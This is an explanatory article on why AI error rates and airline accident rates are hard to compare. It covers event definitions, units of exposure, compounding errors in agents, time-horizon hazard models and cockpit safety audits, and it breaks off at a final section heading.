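# Comparing AI error rates with accident rates in aviation and other safety-critical systems

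## What AI error rates and accident rates count

An AI system's error rate is the share of its answers to a set of prompts that are judged wrong. An industry's accident rate is the number of accidents in a period divided by the activity in that period, such as flights, hours or miles. Writers on AI often compare the two, usually using airlines as the benchmark. Airlines have one or two accidents per million flights, while language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, still get a few per cent of their answers wrong. Dividing the models' error rate by the airlines' accident rate makes the models look tens of thousands of times less safe than flying, but whether that ratio means anything depends on what each rate counts.

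Rob Bowley's blog post *How accurate do GenAI models need to be...* is a typical comparison. Bowley uses safety records to judge how accurate models need to be in systems that are critical to a business. British roads had 0.4 casualties per million miles travelled in 2022, which Bowley writes as a safety rate of 99.99996%. Aviation worldwide had one accident for every 1.26 million flights in 2023. The bar is much lower in health care, which harms about one patient in ten, half of them preventably, so Bowley supposes "for the sake of the argument" that accuracy there would have to exceed 95%. Bowley compares these records with studies in which GPT models were right about 50% to 90% of the time, and concludes that the models could be far from reliable enough for systems a business depends on. The AI figures are now old, but people still make this kind of comparison.

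Bowley's road percentage is based on counting each mile as a trial and each casualty as a failure, whereas the accuracy figures use questions and wrong answers. Because both are percentages, it is easy to forget that a failure is an injured person in the first case and may be a wrong date in the second.

An *error* is an output or action that departs from what was correct or intended, whether or not it causes harm. An *accident* is an event that meets a reporting body's threshold of injury or damage, which differs between bodies. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, defines a serious incident in its glossary as one in which an accident nearly occurred, and says the difference between the two "lies only in the result". Two crews can therefore make the same mistake and only one mistake may lead to an accident that is counted, whereas a language model's error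 rate counts a mistake whether or not it causes harm.

### The four parts of a rate

Any rate of this kind has four parts: the event, the exposure (the amount of activity that goes under the line), the population of cases that qualify, and the way people detect the event. Put together:

rate = detected events that meet the definition ÷ exposure in the same population

SKYbrary's *ICAO Methodology for Accident Rate Calculation and Trending* (2024) defines the airline accident rate as the number of accidents in a year divided by the number of flights that year. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights. For the same year, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counted 85 accidents in about 38 million flights, or 2.2 per million departures.

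For AI, a developer's own measurements are more useful than examination scores because they at least concern real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models released in August 2025, shows that 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for the older model o3. The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI used an AI grading model with web access to detect errors in a later test of the same kind, for GPT-5.2.

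| | OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking | IATA, 2025 | ICAO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A response with at least one major incorrect claim | A death, the loss of the aircraft, or major structural damage costing over $1 million or 10% of the hull's reserve value | A death, a serious injury, or serious damage or structural failure |
| Exposure | Responses | 38.7 million flights | About 38 million flights |
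| Population | ChatGPT traffic with browsing on | Commercial passenger and cargo flights, charters included, on non-piston aircraft of at least 5,700 kg | Scheduled commercial flights on aeroplanes over 5,700 kg |
| Detection | An AI grader with web access, at least in the later test | A task force reviews and classifies each event | States report; a study group checks each report against the definition |
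| Result | 4.8% of responses | 51 accidents, 1.32 per million | 85 accidents, 2.2 per million |

The naive comparison divides one rate by the other. A rate of 4.8% is 48,000 per million, which is about 36,000 times a rate of 1.32 per million.

A small change in any of the four parts, such as the event counted, changes the AI figure a good deal. In the same OpenAI chart, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's individual claims are incorrect, and its responses average 7.2 correct claims each. If those are averages over the same set of answers, each response contained about 7.5 claims on average, of which about 0.34 were incorrect. A writer could therefore use the chart to report an alarming 34 incorrect claims per hundred responses, or a reassuring figure of fewer than five responses per hundred with a *major* incorrect claim. Some of the difference must come from responses that contain several errors, and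 some from counting only major errors in the second figure.

Error rates depend just as much on which cases are sampled and how errors are detected. According to Aigazine, the share of GPT-5 Thinking's responses with a major error rose from 4.8% in OpenAI's first chart to 7.3% in its later document, while the share of its claims that were incorrect fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. The model is nominally the same in both, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or both.

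Newer models make fewer errors, but the absolute improvement is harder to establish. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that OpenAI found responses with a factual error about 68% less common in its updated GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5 Instant. Because this figure is a ratio between two models, it can't be compared with an airline accident rate without the error rate for one of them.

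### Why IATA counted 51 accidents and ICAO 85

The two aviation bodies covered the same airspace in the same year, but ICAO's accident rate was about 1.7 times IATA's, mainly because they treat injuries differently. ICAO's definition, which Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) summarises, includes any event in which someone aboard is seriously injured, even if the aircraft is undamaged. IATA requires a death or expensive damage. Serious injuries include those that require more than 48 hours in hospital and any fracture other than a simple one of a finger, toe or nose. If a flight attendant breaks an ankle in turbulence, ICAO counts an accident, but IATA does not unless there is also costly damage. IATA remarks in its 2022 definitions that ICAO's is "unrelated to cost" and includes many events with minimal financial consequences.

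The European records can be compared event by event. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025) lists 25 accidents on scheduled flights in its European region, which stretches to Russia and Algeria. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists all 51 accidents that IATA counted worldwide. Matched by date and aircraft, only six of ICAO's 25 appear on IATA's list. Of the other 19, six were turbulence encounters, six happened during ground handling, two were evacuations, and one was an abrupt manoeuvre in the air. IATA probably omitted these because such events mostly injure people without damaging the aircraft, but this is an inference, since neither list has a column for injuries. The last four were three collisions on the ground and one bad landing, where the repair cost was presumably below IATA's threshold.

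The abrupt manoeuvre in a Boeing 737 over Sweden in June 2025 appears to be one of two events from that year that Flight Safety Foundation describes. In both, the pilots manoeuvred in response to a collision-avoidance alert, and cabin crew were seriously injured. ICAO's rules count the event over Sweden as an accident even though no collision happened.

Turbulence seems to account for the largest part of the worldwide gap between ICAO's and IATA's accident totals. ICAO's *Safety Report* (2024) classifies 24 of the 66 accidents in 2023 as turbulence accidents. It does not list turbulence among the categories in which aircraft sustained substantial damage that year, so those 24 were counted because people were hurt. For 2025, the Flight Safety Foundation's own database lists 26 turbulence-related accidents, and the difference between ICAO's total and IATA's is 34.

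IATA includes charter and other non-scheduled flights and ICAO's headline figure does not, so the difference in scope would by itself make ICAO's count the smaller one. ICAO did count fewer fatal accidents in 2025, four to IATA's eight. The deaths in four passenger crashes (260 at Ahmedabad, 67 near Washington, 48 in eastern Russia, 12 in Honduras) add up to ICAO's total of 387, so that total cannot include the 15 people who died when a UPS freighter crashed at Louisville, an accident that IATA does count. ICAO's total accident count is therefore the better measure of how often aircraft hurt people, while IATA's includes more of the fatal crashes of large commercial aircraft.

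The Flight Safety Foundation's count for 2025 is larger still, at 101 accidents, 12 of them fatal, because it includes any airliner certified to carry more than 14 passengers, even old piston-engined aircraft.

Definitions also change over time. IATA (2025) first reported 46 accidents for 2024, or 1.13 per million flights. After revising its definition and its flight data, IATA now reports 54 accidents and a rate of 1.42, about a quarter higher. For 2023, Bowley's figure is one accident per 1.26 million flights, or 0.79 per million, while IATA's current table has 1.16 and ICAO's report has 1.87. IATA has also not raised its million-dollar threshold since 2005, so with inflation, slightly lighter damage qualifies each year.

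For 2012, the bodies published a joint rate of 2.4 accidents per million flights. To do this, they first had to agree on which events and aircraft to count. International Airport Review's *Civil and commercial aviation harmonized accident rate drops by 33 per cent* describes the rate as covering events with substantial damage or serious injury on commercial aircraft above 5,700 kg.

Replacing IATA's accident rate of 1.32 with ICAO's 2.2 lowers the ratio of the language model's error rate to the accident rate from about 36,000 to about 22,000, which is still very large. But IATA and ICAO disagree mainly about whether a broken ankle is enough to count as an accident, and that alone changes the rate by most of a factor of two. The definitions of a major incorrect claim and a million-dollar repair have nothing in common.

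### The comparison as an argument

The step from the two rates to "AI is thousands of times less safe" is an argument, and it needs five premises:

1. The two figures use comparable exposure, so that one prompt is as much activity as one flight.
2. They count comparable events, so that a wrong answer is the same sort of thing as an accident.
3. Both describe ordinary use.
4. Both kinds of event add up in the same way, so that twice as many means twice as bad.
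5. Airline flying is the right thing to judge this AI system against.

The argument can still work with a false premise if someone knows how to correct for it. For example, if a piece of work takes twenty prompts, an analyst can convert the error rate per prompt into a rate per piece of work. If one wrong answer in ten thousand leads to an injury, the analyst can convert the error rate into an injury rate. Without such a correction, the argument fails, and the 36,000 is only the result of dividing one number by another.

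The premise about events is the most obviously flawed. Crews also make errors on ordinary flights, but an error affects the accident rate only if something breaks or someone gets hurt. The typical accident isn't a crash, either. Of the 51 accidents IATA recorded in 2025, 43 killed nobody, and the most common type was the tail strike, in which the rear of the fuselage hits the runway.

Some AI error rates reflect ordinary use, and others do not. IATA's accident rate covers a year of commercial flights, including both routine flights and those in bad weather. OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic comes fairly close to that kind of coverage. Other published error rates are not meant to provide it. In August 2026, OpenAI described a set of content-safety tests, built around cases its models had handled badly, as "not representative of average production traffic". Comparing an error rate from tests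 like those with IATA's rate means comparing the hardest cases of one activity with all the cases of another.

Even in aviation, the number of accidents does not measure how much harm they cause. Accidents recorded by ICAO fell from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one crash killed 260 people. IATA publishes a separate measure of fatality risk partly for this reason. AI adds a further complication because millions of people may be using one model, which can give many of them the same wrong answer.

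Bowley's own examples show how much the result depends on the choice of comparator. By OpenAI's first chart, 95.2% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses had no major incorrect claim, which is slightly above Bowley's rough 95% for health care and far below the 99.99996% for roads. Bowley's 95% refers to patients who escape preventable harm, while OpenAI's 95.2% refers to chatbot replies, so the comparison can't show that the model is safe enough for a hospital. It would be just as wrong to conclude from the road figure that the model is unsafe, though people notice this mistake less, perhaps because the conclusion sounds cautious.

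People still have a good reason to compare AI with aviation. A manager or regulator deciding whether to rely on a system needs a standard, because they cannot tell from 4.8% alone whether it is high or low. Few activities have a better-documented standard than flying. IATA names the operator, the aircraft and the date of every accident it counts, and its classification task force includes people from airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions. It restates earlier years when its definition changes, and it reports a fall from 3.72 accidents per million flights in 2005 to 1.32 in 2025. It also publishes how many investigations remain unfinished, and only 63% of the accidents from 2019 to 2023 have a final report. Bowley's practical warning that the last stretch of reliability is the hardest to gain comes from experience with ordinary software and does not depend on the comparison with aviation.

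## Units of exposure: per prompt, per flight and per hour

Dividing an error rate per prompt by an accident rate per flight treats one prompt and one flight as equal amounts of activity. Reliability engineers face a similar problem because some safety systems act only occasionally while others run continuously, so they use a different measure for each. *Probability of failure on demand* is the chance that a system fails on one occasion when it has to act. *Failure rate per hour* is the expected number of failures in an hour of continuous operation.

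Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives an example of both. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England sits idle until something goes wrong, and it had to meet a requirement of 10<sup>-3</sup>, or one failure in a thousand demands. Flight control software never sits idle during a flight, and its requirement might be 10<sup>-9</sup>, or one failure in a billion flight hours. Set side by side, the two numbers make the reactor's requirement look a million times weaker. But they have different units, and converting one into the other takes a third number, the rate at which demands arrive:

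failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

Suppose that trouble at the plant triggers the protection software once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the software would fail about 1.1 × 10<sup>-7</sup> times per hour, which is about 110 times the flight control figure instead of a million times. If the same software protected a plant where trouble came only once a century, the two figures would be almost equal.

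An error rate per prompt is a probability of failure on demand, and multiplying it by the number of prompts a person sends per hour gives an hourly rate. At OpenAI's figure of 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, a person who sends 20 prompts an hour should expect about one response an hour with a major incorrect claim, and a person who sends two should expect one about every ten hours. The conversion assumes that both people ask the sort of question OpenAI sampled, and that the model does no worse when questions come faster, which is a safer assumption for software than for people.

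### Misheard clearances on air traffic control tapes

Aviation also has an error rate that looks tiny in one unit and alarming in another. In the 1990s Kim Cardosi, a researcher at the US Department of Transportation, ran a series of studies of radio traffic between pilots and controllers. When a controller issues a *clearance*, such as an instruction to descend or change radio frequency, the pilot normally repeats it. This *readback* gives the controller a chance to catch a misunderstanding.

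*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) draws on 47 hours of tape from eight American centres that handle aircraft between airports. A former controller and three pilots reviewed the tapes and found 27 communication errors in 3,576 clearances, or 0.76%. At about 76 clearances an hour, that is 0.57 errors an hour, or one every hour and three-quarters. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) repeats the analysis for the facilities that guide aircraft into and out of busy airports.

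| | En route | Approach and departure |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of tape | 47 | 48 |
| Clearances | 3,576 | 9,409 |
| Clearances per hour | 76 | 196 |
| Readback errors | 27 | 81 |
| Errors per clearance | 0.76% | 0.86% |
| Errors per hour | 0.57 | 1.69 |
| Errors the controller left uncorrected | 3 (11%) | 32 (40%) |
| Uncorrected errors per hour | 0.06 | 0.67 |

Approach and en route airspace have nearly the same error rate per clearance, but approach frequencies have three times as many errors per hour because controllers there talk more. Those controllers also catch a smaller share of the errors, so an uncorrected error occurs about every 90 minutes, compared with every 16 hours en route. The error rates per clearance don't show this tenfold difference.

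*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) puts the rate at close to one readback error an hour on each frequency across all four settings, including control towers and ground traffic. It calls the error rate per message "astonishingly low" and the hourly numbers for the same errors "quite startling". Controllers corrected 66% of the errors on average. They left 37% uncorrected in towers and 50% on ground frequencies.

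These hourly rates apply only to hours like the ones on the tapes. The two studies in the table left out very quiet periods, such as the middle of the night, and took about half their tape from hours of high workload. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, nevertheless applied one error an hour to two frequencies at each of about 500 American towers over six years. Their results imply about 52 million errors, but that figure assumes every frequency is as busy at three in the morning as at midday, so the true total is probably well below it.

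The tapes also can't reveal every misunderstanding. En route, pilots answered 6% of clearances with a bare acknowledgement such as "roger", so the controller had nothing to check. In one of these cases, the pilot had to call back for the right frequency. Counting rules also affect the error rate. Chen and colleagues cite a later study of approach control that found errors in 6% of readbacks and reported that 92% of those errors went uncorrected. Its authors thought that a different method might explain much of the gap.

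### Why a prompt is an unstable unit

The error rate varies with the amount of information in a clearance. On the en route tapes, pilots read back seven of the 1,733 single-item clearances incorrectly, or 0.4%. Clearances with five or more items accounted for only 4% of the total but 26% of the errors. On the approach tapes, the error rate rose from 0.7% of readbacks for messages with one item to 3.6% for those with five. It then fell to 1.7% for messages with seven or more items, perhaps because many of the longest messages are routine and pilots know what to expect.

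Prompts vary far more than clearances do. A request for the capital of Mongolia counts as one prompt, and so does an instruction to an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor) to build and test a piece of software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

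An error rate per prompt can change while the model stays the same, because users can change what they ask it to do. Suppose a model gets 1% of short questions wrong and fails at 50% of long tasks. If one prompt in a hundred is a long task, its overall error rate is about 1.5%. If users come to trust it and one prompt in ten is a long task, the rate rises to 5.9%. A chart of this rate over time would make the model appear to be getting worse, even though users were only giving it harder work.

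Flights vary in length much less than prompts do, and much of the risk comes from take-off and landing, regardless of the distance flown. For example, tail strikes, the most common type of accident on IATA's list for 2025, happen during take-off or landing. This makes the flight a reasonably stable unit for measuring accident rates, whereas the prompt is not a stable unit for measuring error rates.

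### How errors compound over steps

One way to deal with prompts of different sizes is to divide the work into steps. Let each step go wrong with probability *p*. The chance that one step goes right is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, an agent has a 36.6% chance (0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting every step right and a 63.4% chance of making at least one error. Its chance of having made no errors drops below half at the 69th step. To complete all 100 steps without error 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

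The formula gives the chance of at least one error during the task. This equals the chance that the task *fails* only if no error is corrected, and many are, as when an agent sees a failed test and fixes the bug. If the agent or a colleague catches a share *r* of errors before they do damage, *p* falls to *p*(1 − *r*). With the catch rate of the en route controllers, who missed three of 27 errors, the 63% chance of failure over 100 steps falls to about 11%. With the catch rate on the approach frequencies, it falls only to 33%. The formula therefore greatly overstates the chance of failure in work where mistakes show up quickly and the agent can undo them, such as code with good tests. It is more accurate where mistakes stay hidden or a step can't be undone, such as a payment or a sent email.

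It is also too pessimistic when errors cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for the agent and have no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average is still 1%, but all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones succeed, so 43% of tasks contain an error instead of 63%.

The formula can also be wrong in the other direction. If each step gets harder as the task gets longer, an error rate measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones.

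### Ord's constant-hazard model

Steps are hard to count in real work such as fixing a bug, so METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

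A horizon at 50% is of little use to anyone who wants to compare agents with safety-critical systems, where a coin toss is not good enough. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to get from one to the other. In Ord's model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it has come. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard*. It is the compounding formula again, with the steps made as small as one likes, and it gives

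success at task length *t* = 2<sup>−*t*/T50</sup>

where T50 is the 50% horizon. The agent succeeds at half the tasks of length T50, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's illustration, an agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

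To find the length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, set the formula equal to 0.99 and solve for *t*:

T99 = T50 × ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0145 × T50

The 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For an agent with a T50 of one working week, or 40 hours, the 99% horizon is 35 minutes and the 99.9% horizon is three and a half minutes. At the one-in-a-billion failure rate of flight control, the formula gives a task that would take a person a fifth of a millisecond, which is too short for the model to describe meaningfully.

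The model also converts a horizon into a failure rate per hour. A T50 of 40 hours means a hazard of about 1.7% per hour of human work. If the agent finishes that 40 hours of work in four hours, its failure rate per hour of running is ten times as high. Any comparison with a rate per flight hour needs to state which of these hours it uses.

### How the model has fared

If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, which can be checked against METR's data. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a quarter, and judged this close enough given the noise. Across models, though, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, from early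 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon should have been nearly four hours, but METR estimated about one.

As tasks get longer, success rates thus fall sooner than Ord's model predicts, and then fall more slowly. One explanation is that the hazard declines during a task, so an agent that survives the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. The Weibull curve, a common way to describe this, adds an exponent *κ* to Ord's formula: success = 2<sup>−(*t*/T50)<sup>*κ*</sup></sup>. The hazard is constant when *κ* = 1 and declines when *κ* is below 1. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that an analyst named Hamilton fitted this curve and got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord has since given up the original hypothesis, writing (as quoted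 by Zhao) that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life".

The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% and a great deal at 99%. These are the horizons it implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (*κ* = 1) | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.9 | 11 hours | 22 minutes |
| METR's type of curve (log-logistic), with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% one | 8 hours | 12 minutes |
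| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 17, so Ord's figure of one seventieth is best read as an upper estimate.

Zhao accepts that the curve bends but disputes the explanation. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If each task had its own constant hazard, the hard ones would drop out early and leave a curve that looks as if the hazard declined. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated such tasks, a Weibull fit returned a *κ* of 0.53. An apparent decline in hazard across many tasks is therefore no evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works on a task.

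Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two. If each task has its own constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that a single run of a two-hour task succeeds. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a declining hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the older release of the data, and for three of the five strong models that the strictest version of the test could cover in the newer release. This finding is fragile, because it disappeared for all ten strong models in the newer release when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times.

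It also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on a synthetic task in which a model looks up entries in lists, one step at a time, and a program can check each step. When the open model gpt-oss-20b had to do 96 steps instead of 48, its chance of getting the first 48 right fell by about 31 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. The test covered only two open models on one artificial task, so it is weak evidence about agents doing office work, but it is a direct example of steps getting harder because the task is longer, which the compounding formula leaves out.

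This dispute hardly matters for predicting how often an agent will fail at a mixed batch of two-hour tasks, because the overall curve already gives the average failure rate. It matters for deciding what to do about the failures. If hazards differ between tasks, it helps to find out which tasks the agent is bad at. If the hazard rises within each task, it helps to break long tasks into shorter ones.

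Human time is a rough measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. A constant hazard is clearly wrong in that range, because it would turn a 99% success rate at three minutes into 90% at 30, while Fithian's curve implies a much smaller drop. Nearly all the 99% horizons in the table fall in this range, so small changes in the data could change them a lot.

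The 50% horizons in the formula are uncertain too. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which even under a constant hazard puts the 99% horizon between five minutes and an hour. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that systematic errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. After revising its own task set, METR (2026) wrote that the work had shown how important it is to define which tasks a horizon is supposed to cover. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

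The trend is more certain than the levels. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, and Faisal gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach the present 50% horizon, which would have taken four years at the pace of early 2025 and would now take less than two. The wait would be longer with the steeper curves in the table, but an error rate per task from even a year ago is a poor guide to how agents perform today.

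### By trip, by hour and by distance

Suppose that all the rates are known exactly. The choice of unit can still decide which option looks safer, and travel is the standard example. These are British government figures for deaths among travellers between 1990 and 2000:

| Deaths per billion | Journeys | Hours | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 4.3 | 11.1 | 0.4 |
| Rail | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Car | 40 | 130 | 3.1 |
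| Air | 117 | 30.8 | 0.05 |

Flying was the safest of the four modes of transport per kilometre, about 60 times as safe as driving. Per journey, it was the most dangerous, nearly three times as dangerous as driving. Per hour, it was level with the train. All three rates are correct. Dividing the per-journey rate by the per-kilometre rate gives an average length of about 2,300 kilometres for a flight and 13 kilometres for a car journey, which explains why those two comparisons with driving differ so much.

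Which column to use depends on the decision. Someone travelling from London to Rome will cover roughly the same distance by car or by plane, so distance is the right unit. Someone deciding whether to take a foreign holiday at all should look at the risk of the journey. The unit should be whatever stays the same when the person switches between options. Sometimes the choice doesn't matter. Motorcycles were worse than all four in every column, with 1,640 deaths per billion journeys, 4,840 per billion hours and 109 per billion kilometres.

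The ranking of two AI tools can reverse in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of quick questions wrong, with each question saving its user a minute, and an agent fails at half of its tasks, each of which would take a person a 40-hour week. Per prompt, the agent is 50 times worse. Per hour of human work attempted, the chatbot makes 0.6 errors and the agent has 0.0125 failures, so the agent is 48 times better. A company with a week's work to hand over should compare its options per week of work done, since the error rate per prompt is almost irrelevant to its choice. It should also count the cost of finding and repairing a failure with each option.

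The same rule applies to the comparison with airlines. People choose between sending a prompt and doing the same task another way, not between sending a prompt and taking a flight, so no unit stays the same across prompts and flights. The ratio of 36,000 therefore doesn't help anyone make a decision.

### What a small rate adds up to

Writers who find rates too abstract often use totals instead. In July 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day from about 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI. Traffic has probably grown since then, so the calculations below probably underestimate current totals.

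Suppose one chatbot response in a million contained an error serious enough to hurt someone. That rate would be slightly lower than IATA's 1.32 accidents per million flights, but it would produce 2,500 such errors a day, or more than 900,000 a year, compared with the 51 accidents IATA counted in 2025. A journalist could truthfully report either that the chatbot was safer per use than flying or that it caused about 18,000 times as many serious events as the world's airlines, because people use the chatbot far more often than airlines fly.

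Totals matter to a health service, which has to treat everyone who gets hurt, whatever the rate, and to a regulator with limited staff, which has reason to look first at the products with the most victims. A total means little to an individual user until it is converted into a risk per user. In July 2025 the average user sent between three and four messages a day, or about 1,300 a year. At one serious error per million responses, about one user in 770 would encounter a serious error in a year.

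Even that average can greatly understate the risk to some users. Suppose that all the serious errors came in answers about drug doses, and that only 1% of users ever asked about them. There would still be 2,500 serious errors a day, but they would all affect that 1%, each of whom could expect one about every eight years.

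## From error to accident

An error rate does not show how many of the errors hurt anyone. Airlines have unusually good evidence on this because, since the 1990s, many have let trained observers record what goes wrong in the cockpit on ordinary flights. The observers find errors on most flights, but hardly any of those flights end in an accident.

### Threats, errors and undesired aircraft states

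The observers classify what they see with a model called *threat and error management*. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) defines a *threat* as something outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex and needs the crew's attention, such as a thunderstorm, a faulty thrust reverser or a dispatcher's mistake about the fuel load. A crew *error* is something the crew does wrong, such as dialling in the wrong altitude or skipping a checklist item.

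An error that nobody corrects can put the aircraft into an *undesired aircraft state*, which is a position, speed, attitude or configuration that results from the crew's error and clearly reduces the safety margin. Examples are an approach that is too fast and a turn towards the wrong taxiway. This is not yet an accident, because the crew can still recover.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) describes three real cases. On the first flight, the first officer entered a wrong waypoint in the flight computer before departure, and a routine cross-check caught it. On the second, one pilot directed the other onto the wrong runway while taxiing, and the crew had to consult the airport chart and taxi off the runway. On the third, the captain pressed the altitude-hold button twice while levelling off at about 22,000 feet, which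 turned the function on and then immediately off. Neither pilot noticed, but the captain saw that the aircraft had left its assigned altitude and flew it back.

### The Line Operations Safety Audit

The observations began in 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Check flights could not settle this, because pilots may fly differently when someone is grading them. Researchers at the University of Texas therefore developed what became the *Line Operations Safety Audit*, or LOSA.

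*Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, by Klinect, Murray and colleagues, describes the rules for these audits. An observer takes the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight and records no names, dates or flight numbers. Any crew can refuse, and the observer then finds another flight. The airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot. After more than 2,200 flights, the developers knew of no case in which anyone had done so.

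Other rules are meant to make the counts accurate. Observers train for five days, watch no more than about 15 flights each, and often spend three or four hours writing up each one. Analysts and airline staff then review all the errors and correct coding mistakes, such as counting a missed callout as an error when the airline's procedures never required it.

Pilots may still take more care when an observer is sitting behind them, which would make the counts too low. But the effect has limits. Werfelman (2013) reports in *Intentionally Noncompliant* that some crews talk in front of the observer about breaking the airline's procedures.

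Merritt and Klinect give these figures for 25 audits between 2002 and 2006:

| | Total or share | Per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Flights observed | 4,532 | |
| Threats | 19,053 | 4.2 |
| Crew errors | 13,675 | 3.0 |
| Flights with at least one crew error | About 80% | |
| Errors that the crew did not detect or respond to | About 45% | |
| Errors that the crew mismanaged | About 25% | |
| Errors that led directly to an undesired aircraft state | 19% | |
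| Undesired aircraft states | 2,589, on about a third of flights | 0.57 |

A *mismanaged* error is one that led to another error or to an undesired aircraft state. Crews mismanaged 25% of errors but failed to notice or respond to about 45%, so at least 20% of all errors had neither consequence even though nobody in the cockpit responded to them. A controller may have caught some of these. Others probably never mattered, such as a callout that one pilot omitted when both could see the altitude.

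How often crews mismanage an error depends heavily on its type. Procedural errors, such as omitted callouts, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of the mismanaged ones. Errors in handling the aircraft made up a third of all errors and three-quarters of the mismanaged ones. These shares imply that crews mismanaged a little over half of their handling errors and about one in eight of their procedural errors, so the average of 25% doesn't describe either type well.

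Airlines use the audits to find weaknesses before they lead to an accident. Continental Airlines learned from its 1996 audit that its crews had trouble with checklists and lacked clear guidance on when to abandon an approach. Among other changes, it gave all its pilots a day's training in threat and error management. In a 2000 audit, approaches outside the airline's criteria were down 70%. Continental's accidents were too rare to measure that improvement.

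Newer figures are less complete. The LOSA Collaborative, a company James Klinect founded to run the audits, had more than 25,000 observations by 2016. Werfelman reports results Klinect presented in 2013, from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines. Crews made errors on nearly all of the flights, and about 35% of the flights involved an unstable approach or a deviation in speed, altitude or course.

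Werfelman gives no overall average, but we can calculate a range from the other figures. Observers saw at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49% of flights. Flights with none averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with exactly one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. The overall average must therefore be between about 3.0 and 4.7 unintentional errors per flight. Counting deliberate departures as errors too brings the total to at least 3.5 per flight, somewhat above the average for 2002 to 2006.

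The counts also vary considerably between samples. Crews made errors on 64% of the 1,310 flights by American airlines cited in Flight Safety Foundation's 2005 article, compared with 80% in the larger archive. Flight Safety Foundation reports elsewhere that IranAir averaged 2.19 threats per flight in its first audit. That is about half the archive's average.

### About one accident per two million crew errors

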